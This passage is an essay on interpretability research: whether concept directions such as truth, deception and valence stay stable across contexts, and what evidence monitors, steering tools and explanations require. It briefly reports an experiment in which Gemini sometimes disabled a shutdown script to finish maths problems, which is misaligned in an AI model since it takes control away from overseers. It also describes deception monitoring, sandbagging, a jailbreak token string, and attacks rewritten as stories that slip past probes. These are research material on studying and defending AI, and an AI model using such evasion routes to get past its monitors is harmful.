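Whether two codes are different depends on what counts as a decoder. In the model that stores truth along d for cities and along −d for numbers, suppose that another part of the activation, t, is 1 for cities and −1 for numbers. The product t × (a·d) is then positive for true statements about either subject, so a single rule works for both, though it isn't linear. If we allow complicated enough decoders, any collection of local codes becomes a single scheme as long as the activation also shows which one applies, whereas a change of sign is enough to make two codes if the decoder must be a single direction.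 Harding's restriction to decoders that the later layers could plausibly implement is sensible because it ties the answer to the model. It doesn't settle many cases yet, since researchers know so little about what those layers do.

A change in how a model encodes a concept is also easy to confuse with a change in what the model is tracking. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* began with a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers. After the user declared opposite day and the conversation included two reversed answers, the direction ranked false answers above true ones. It may have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts to the direction's training data, so that it had to separate truth from expected behaviour. The improved direction still reversed on disputed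 questions during long conversations, such as one in which the model gradually describes itself as a god with spiritual powers.

Gemma's own answers also changed after that conversation. Its accuracy on questions about the spiritual claims fell from 77.8% to 0%, but its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. In another test, the prompt contained an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, and the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories clearly presented as stories had much less effect.

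The direction may have changed its meaning from "true" to "false" on the disputed questions, or it may have meant something like "true according to whoever is speaking" all along. The swings during the argument fit the second description better, and the researchers also think the model is playing a role and has not changed its beliefs. On that reading, the direction represents the same thing throughout, and "true" is the wrong label for it. But the researchers measured the activations after the answer had appeared in the text, so they couldn't verify what role these representations play in producing it.

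### Could the relations stay the same?

Even if no fixed vector represents a concept across contexts, the arrangement of several concepts might stay the same. Suppose three numbers have the activations (1, 0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 0, 0) in one task, and (0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 1, 4) in another. Vector stability fails because the step from the first number to the second is perpendicular to the corresponding step in the other task. Detection transfer fails because a probe along the first coordinate gives every number in the second task a score of 0. Yet the distances between the numbers are 1, √5 and √10 in both tasks, so the two triangles have the same shape.

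*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (July 2026) examined how context moves a model's representations of concepts. The researchers put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept") and into five others, which asked for information such as the word's category or the feelings it evokes. They measured how far, and in which direction, each of the five moved a word's activation from its position under the neutral prompt.

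Context moved the words partly in parallel, whereas adding a fixed vector would have moved them all exactly in parallel. The typical word moved at about 38 to 50 degrees to the average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions. The remaining differences didn't follow any one pattern, as the main direction of variation accounted for only 7% to 15% of the total. Abstract words moved in more scattered directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

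The relations among these movements were much more consistent. Knowing which words moved alike in Qwen2.5-7B helped predict how other words would move in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, and shuffling that information removed the advantage. The researchers suggest that concepts are stable because the relations among their context-dependent representations stay consistent, and flexible because context moves each representation differently. However, they measured that consistency between models, so the result doesn't show that relations survive a change of context inside one model. Two models could match each other on every prompt even if their shared arrangement changed completely from one prompt to the next.

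A few months earlier, in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, the same researchers (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared how single models represent the numbers 1 to 9 in different tasks. They used activations from sentences on tasks including quantities, sums, comparisons and the next number in a sequence. In a mathematical version of Qwen2.5, the main directions of variation in one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. Yet across the models they studied, the arrangements of the numbers in different tasks nearly coincided after shifting, rotating and rescaling. The remaining mismatch averaged about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled which number was which.

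A second comparison allowed more general linear maps and gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between most pairs of tasks. The tasks about odd and even numbers and about primes matched the others less well. This comparison is weaker evidence than the first because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, some linear map will take nine points in general position exactly onto any other nine, even unrelated ones. Hu and colleagues limited the number of dimensions, which helps, but they give no shuffled baseline for these correlations. They also took each activation at the number itself, so some of the shared arrangement may come from the same word appearing in every task.

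#### Two points have no shape

Relations are less helpful for a concept with only two values. Two points have only one distance between them, so shifting, rotating and rescaling can always move one pair exactly onto another. If researchers compared only the average honest activation and the average deceptive one, any two contexts would match. A useful test would need more points, such as the averages for lies, misleading truths, honest mistakes, jokes and fiction. Researchers could then check whether lies stay nearer to misleading truths than to honest mistakes when the language or the task changes.

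Some philosophers treat structure as central to representation. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss five conditions from the literature, one of which is that the structure of the representations must mirror the structure of what they represent. Colour is a common example. Yetman describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed a GPT model sixty colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The correct name was among its three likeliest answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they had paired codes and names at random. When they rotated the pairings, so that the colours had new codes but kept their positions relative to one another, the figure was 36%. The model can't have memorised the rotated pairs, so it was presumably relying on the relations between the colours.

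That experiment tested behaviour but didn't locate the relations in the activations. Hu and colleagues found relations between numbers in the activations but didn't change any of them to see what the model would do. The shared arrangement could be a by-product of numbers appearing in similar sentences, with a separate mechanism reading the code for each task. To test this, one could fit the rotation between two tasks on eight of the numbers, use it to move the ninth number's activation from one task into the other, and check whether the model treats it as that number.

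A subspace is simpler to look for. If truth lies along e₁ in one domain and along e₂ in another, the plane containing both directions could stay fixed while the direction within it changed with the context. Ablating that plane should disrupt the model's use of truth in both domains. But saying that a larger subspace represents the concept is a weaker claim. The whole activation space contains every code in every context, and ablating it would disrupt everything. A candidate subspace therefore has to be small, and ablating it should disrupt the behaviour in question more, and everything else less, than ablating other subspaces of the same size.

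### Which contexts count?

Whether a vector, an arrangement or a subspace has to stay the same, researchers must choose the contexts in which to check it. Almost anything passes if the contexts are similar enough. For example, if all the prompts use one template, a direction that tracks the template's wording will look stable. But a range wide enough to include texts in a cipher the model can't read would make a probe for any concept fail.

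The philosopher Robert Nozick faced this problem when he asked what makes a fact objective. He answered that an objective fact is invariant under all admissible transformations, an idea David Lopez-Paz takes up in *Against All Likelihood*. The length of a moving rod depends on who measures it, so it isn't objective in this sense. The spacetime interval, a certain combination of distances in space and time, is objective because it is the same for every observer moving at a steady speed. Changing the observer is an admissible transformation, but sawing the rod in half isn't, because that changes the thing we are asking about.

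Nozick conceded that invariance can't be a complete criterion, since it depends on which transformations we choose. Lopez-Paz also quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that identifying the essential features of a problem means defining the changes that leave it essentially the same. If so, listing the admissible contexts for testing a concept already partly defines it.

For example, a model selling a used car might falsely tell the buyer that the car has never been in a crash. Whether a deception score should stay high after a change to this scene depends on what deception is.

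| Change to the scene | If deception is saying what one takes to be false | If deception is trying to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Translate it into French | Stay high | Stay high |
| The model learns that the buyer has already seen the repair bills | Stay high | Probably fall |
| The model gives a true but misleading answer instead | Fall | Stay high |

If a direction's score falls when the buyer has seen the bills, the direction fails the invariance test under the first definition and passes under the second. Running the test on more scenes wouldn't settle which definition is right, so researchers have to decide that before they can interpret the result.

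Nozick held that scientists work out the objective facts and the admissible transformations together, revising each in light of the other. Researchers could likewise begin with changes that everyone agrees are admissible, such as translation, and see how the model groups the harder cases. If one direction responded to lies and misleading truths but not to false statements made to a buyer who already knew the truth, that would be some reason to think the model tracks attempts to mislead.

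But this freedom to revise is easy to abuse. Whenever a direction fails on a new kind of lie, its defender can say that the new kind isn't really deception, and after enough exclusions any direction will pass. In Nozick's account, new transformations can lead to new predictions that scientists can test. Interpretability researchers could likewise make testable predictions when they revise. Someone who excludes reflexive lies, for example, should predict which untested kinds of lie the direction will detect and which it will miss.

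#### Letting the use decide

The best reply is that researchers can choose the contexts beforehand based on the direction's intended use, without knowing what deception really is. Woodward's account allows this, because it treats a relation as always invariant under some particular range of changes.

A company that wants to monitor a coding agent for deception needs a probe that works across programming languages, in long sessions and with users who write in Spanish or Hindi. The probe doesn't have to work on poems or murder mysteries. The company's purpose also helps define deception. It wants to know whether a report would mislead the user about what the agent did, so a true but misleading report counts as deception, while a false sentence in a test file doesn't. If the company writes down the definition and the range of cases before it looks at any results, it can't drop the awkward cases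 later, and the test is neither trivial nor impossible to pass.

This works well for the claim that a probe is fit for its purpose, but is less convincing for the claim that a direction is the model's concept. A publisher that wanted to flag lying characters in novels would choose other contexts, and the same direction in the same model might pass the company's test and fail the publisher's. It would be odd if the model's concepts depended on who was using the probe. Yetman's complaint about representing a feature only relative to a task also applies here.

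No one can list all the contexts of use in advance, either. A sample of real sessions will cover the common ones but may miss the rare cases that a monitor is largely meant to catch.

For a claim about the model itself, researchers could define the relevant contexts as those in which the model's behaviour depends on the property, in the spirit of Yetman's account. For instance, the model might say one thing to a buyer who could be fooled and another to a buyer who couldn't. This would rule out the unreadable cipher and stop researchers from dropping a context just because their direction failed there. They would still need a working definition of deception to recognise the behaviour, so the choice of contexts would be less arbitrary but still partly theirs.

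## What evidence should each kind of claim require?

A company that monitors a coding agent and a researcher who describes a model's concepts should test a direction in different contexts and gather different kinds of evidence. The table matches five claims about a direction with the evidence each seems to need.

| Claim | Vector stability | Detection transfer | Causal effect | Effect transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
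| It can monitor a known setting | No | To new data from that setting | No | No |
| It can monitor for unforeseen cases | No | To kinds of case left out of training | Helpful, not required | No |
| It is a steering tool | No | No | Yes | Across the intended uses |
| It explains one behaviour | No | No | Yes, including when removed | No |
| It is the model's concept | Only if the claim is about one fixed vector | Yes | Yes | Yes, but its role must transfer, not always its effect on the output |

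### Two invented directions

In this invented example, researchers fit two candidate deception directions, A and B, on role-play and test them in four contexts. They also subtract each direction while the model runs and measure how many percentage points the share of deceptive answers falls. Subtracting random directions of the same length changes that share by up to 2 points either way.

| Context | AUROC of A | Fall with A | AUROC of B | Fall with B |
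|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.95 | 1 | 0.97 | 40 |
| Sales emails | 0.94 | 0 | 0.70 | 35 |
| Coding reports | 0.93 | 2 | 0.62 | 3 |
| Sandbagging | 0.92 | 1 | 0.55 | −5 |

Direction A supports a detection claim in all four contexts, so it could be useful as a monitor there. Its AUROC falls very little except in role-play, which is some reason to expect it to work in a fifth context. It doesn't support an effect claim in any of the four, because random directions have as much effect.

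Direction B is a good detector only for role-play, but it could be a steering tool for both role-play and sales emails if it leaves other behaviour intact. Someone choosing steering vectors by AUROC on sales emails would have rejected it. Its average effect over the four contexts is 18 points, but you can't tell from that average that it slightly increases sandbagging. B might also help explain why the model deceives in the first two contexts.

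Neither direction is a good candidate for the model's concept of deception, since A has no clear effect and B covers too little. They might be the reading and writing vectors for one concept, but nothing in the table shows this. The table doesn't report vector stability either. Refitting A on sales emails could give a very different vector with the same AUROC.

### Monitoring a known setting

Someone who runs a monitor needs to know how many cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose the scores of honest and deceptive answers form two bell curves of equal width. If the threshold is set to flag 1% of honest answers, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50% of deceptive ones, and a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 catches 37%. If one role-play answer in a hundred is deceptive, then among 10,000 answers the monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50 of the 100 deceptive ones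 and raises 99 false alarms.

For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best probes made about as few errors as language models that classified the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed such probes in its products. This use didn't require showing that the probes capture Gemini's concept of a cyberattack, or that steering along them has any effect.

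The researchers did have to know the setting, however. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones. A 100-token request makes up a ten-thousandth of the average in a million-token prompt, so it barely affects the score. A second linear probe, trained the same way but scored by the peak of a running average, missed 2% of the long attacks. But it flagged 14% of harmless long prompts, up from 0.5%. The direction may have been adequate, and much of the trouble may have come from how the probe combined its scores.

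The researchers then designed probes that look for the most suspicious short stretch of text. One, trained only on short prompts, missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1% of the harmless long prompts. But it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

### If a probe works, why ask for more?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has a good reason to judge methods by tasks. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it scored by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few features. Higher scores were little guide to whether the features were useful. The team had also predicted that probes built on interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but when it tested probes on the task, they mostly didn't. An invariance requirement could have the same problem if nobody checks whether directions that meet it make better monitors.

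The team also recommends trying simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished some maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers specified that shutdown did, Gemini always complied, so they could explain the behaviour without studying any activations.

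Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the stand-in but fail on the goal. They cite the same failure of probes built on sparse autoencoders. In their view, the failure on new data was predictable because the training data hadn't settled which features the probe should rely on. Similarly, a probe trained only on instructed lies can score well and still fail on unprompted ones. Researchers can work out what to test by asking what the training data leaves unsettled.

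For a known setting, the pragmatic view seems right. It is enough for a probe to pass on a fair sample of the cases it will face, at least until those cases change. For unforeseen cases, Joshi and colleagues have the better argument, but their guarantees rest on assumptions about how the data vary, which can also fail after deployment. Google DeepMind accepts part of the objection, since it tells researchers to keep asking how a stand-in task could differ from the real goal and what happens on different data.

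A monitor for unforeseen kinds of deception should detect several kinds that its developers left out of training, in tests that vary the known shortcuts separately. The signal it reads doesn't need to have a causal effect, but if removing that signal greatly reduced several kinds of deception, that would be some reason to expect new kinds to depend on it too, and so to show up on the monitor.

### Steering and explaining

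A steering tool should be tested for whether it works wherever people will use it, whether it beats a control, and what else it changes. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, report evidence on the last two for an attack that adds a string of apparently meaningless tokens to a harmful request. They identified the concept vectors that the string shifted most and steered against the shift. In Qwen3-8B, the average score for harmful compliance fell from 0.527 to 0.079, compared with 0.377 for random directions. In a Llama model, it fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions. Refusals of ordinary requests stayed below 1%.

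A steering tool doesn't need a stable vector. If many vectors have equivalent effects, as in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, someone who only wants the effect can use any of them.

To show that a direction explains a behaviour, researchers also have to remove the direction. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models move through a maze described in text, where an unavoidable wind carried them to a tile worth either 15 points or −15. In some runs, the prompt announced the destination three steps ahead. The difference in mean activations between good and bad outcomes gave a candidate direction for valence, meaning how good or bad something is for the model.

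A bad announcement normally moves Qwen3-4B's activations some way along this direction. Adding the same amount in runs without an announcement changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while random directions changed at most 1%, so the direction steers the model weakly. But a bad announcement changed about 41% of moves, and removing the direction only reduced the difference between the model's moves after good and bad news from 0.313 to 0.303 on the researchers' measure.

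The direction therefore explains little of the announcement's effect, at least at the point where Li and colleagues removed it. The news could have reached the output through other tokens or layers. After they trained the model on mazes with reinforcement learning, removing such directions at three layers reduced the difference by 19%, compared with 2% before training. Valence directions could be part of the explanation in the trained model. That explanation needn't hold for other tasks if the researchers claim it only for the maze.

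### Calling it the model's concept

Someone who calls this direction the model's concept of valence predicts that its reading after the wind will depend on how good the outcome was, not on the wording or an earlier announcement.

The direction passed the wording test. Li and colleagues fitted it in Qwen3-4B on runs that reported the result as a signed number, and its AUROC fell only from 0.670 on those runs to 0.648 on runs that reported the result in a sentence. Changing the history lowered the score much more. A direction fitted on announced runs scored 0.830 on such runs but 0.580 on unannounced ones, even though the model had just read the same explicit score change in both. In another test, replacing the announcement in recorded runs with its opposite reversed the average difference between the readings for good and bad outcomes, but replacing the later report of where the model had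 landed had little effect.

These results are evidence against a score that depends only on the outcome. They are compatible with a concept of valence that includes expectations, as some theories of emotion do. But anyone who adopts that account after seeing the results needs a new test for it. Li and colleagues recommend stating beforehand which changes should leave the reading unchanged, which should alter it, and what the reading should causally affect.

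Calling a direction the model's concept implies that the direction represents the concept and that the model uses it, so this claim requires evidence of both detection and causal effect. The direction's role in the computation has to transfer across contexts, but its effect on the output can change. For example, a truth direction's effect on the output should reverse when the model lies. The vector itself should also be stable if the claim is that one fixed vector is the concept. If the model could represent the concept with a subspace or a pair of vectors, researchers should test those instead.

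Joshi and colleagues also suggest that different uses require identifying the model's variables to different degrees. A yes-or-no classifier needs only a representation in which a linear boundary separates the classes. Steering may require only finding the subspace that carries the concept, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires separating the individual variables.

### Would the same data give the same vector?

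Before asking whether a vector is stable across contexts, researchers should check whether they can reproduce it within a single context. A split-half test divides the examples at random, fits a vector on each half and compares the two vectors.

Scherbakov and colleagues computed vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 matched stories about each concept, in five languages and ten genres. The vector was the difference in mean activations between the two sets of stories. Vectors computed from separate halves of the stories had a median cosine similarity of 0.994 to 0.995, depending on the model.

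With only 8 stories per side, two independently fitted vectors had a cosine of just 0.39 to 0.47, but each separated new stories with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. If the errors in two vectors are unrelated, their cosine is roughly the square of the cosine each has with the direction they would approach with more data. A cosine of 0.43 between them then means that each has a cosine of about 0.66 with that direction, which can be enough for detection.

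A low cosine between the directions found in two contexts may reflect too little data. A standard correction divides it by the geometric mean of the two contexts' split-half cosines. If the split-half cosine is 0.6 in each context and the cosine between contexts is 0.45, the corrected figure is 0.75. Concepts also differ in how much data they need. Truthfulness versus lying was among the slowest 5% to settle in all three models tested, and pairs tended to settle more slowly when their two sides used similar words.

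Comparing split halves of a dataset can't detect a bias that both halves share. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) had two language models write contrasting texts for six concepts from identical prompts. They then used each model's texts to fit concept vectors in a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The split-half cosines were 0.85 to 0.99, but the cosine between the two writers' vectors averaged only 0.667. It was 0.953 for creativity but −0.248 for repetition, meaning that the repetition vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, even though both sets of texts looked correct.

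Scherbakov and colleagues compared vectors fitted on different writers' stories and found a median cosine of about 0.87. Vectors fitted on one writer's stories still separated the other's almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998. The lower agreement in the other study wasn't caused by too few examples, since its split halves agreed well. Scherbakov and colleagues may have found higher agreement because they paired stories with the same setup, but the two studies also used different concepts and models. Whatever the reason, anyone who attributes a direction to the model should fit it on texts from more than one writer.

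For a monitor, agreement between scores matters more than agreement between vectors. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people into two halves and fitted a direction for shared preferences on each half. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.372, but their scores correlated at 0.92. The direction from one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, almost the same as the 67.2% from the other half's own direction.

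### What an error bound covers

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a way to put error bounds on causal claims. Researchers first state which inputs and interventions the claim covers and how often each should occur. They give every test a score from 0 to 1, draw tests at random from that population and average the scores. If they fix the number of tests, n, beforehand, then with 95% confidence the true average is within

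√(ln(40) / 2n)

of the measured one. For 1,000 tests, this is 0.043.

That guarantee fails if researchers watch the results and stop when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses wider bounds that hold at every point during the experiment. The simplest bound is 0.095 after 1,000 tests. A sharper one narrows faster when the scores vary little, and it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments. In GPT-2 Small, for example, copying the activations of 13 attention heads from an intact prompt into a corrupted one restored an average of 97% of the model's preference for the right name. It took 357 tests to certify that the true average was at least 95%.

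In the invented example, each prompt gives a score of −1, 0 or 1, depending on whether steering makes the answer deceptive, leaves it unchanged or makes it honest. This range is twice as wide as one from 0 to 1, so the bound doubles. About 50 prompts would show that B's 40-point effect on role-play isn't zero, but showing the same for A's 2-point effect on coding reports would take over 18,000. A small test that finds no effect for A therefore can't rule out a weak one.

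Researchers can also sample more of the interventions that seem likely to fail. If they sample one kind four times as often as the claim specifies, they count each of those results a quarter as much. If they test 20 directions and report the best, they need a stricter bound for each.

The bounds apply only to the population the researchers declared. Asiaee took simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits and tested them by swapping the values of some hidden neurons between images. One version kept half of the neurons in a layer. When each retained neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, its answers matched the original network's 99% of the time, and 64 tests certified a match rate of at least 90%. With a 50% chance, its answers matched only 69% of the time, which doesn't contradict the certificate because the certificate covered only the 10% condition.

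Asiaee also separates estimating an effect from identifying what produces it. A narrow bound on B's effect in role-play wouldn't show that B carries deception, and it wouldn't apply to sandbagging. Researchers could get a bound for sandbagging by sampling sandbagging prompts, but they can't get one for the unforeseen cases a monitor will face, because nobody can sample those at random.
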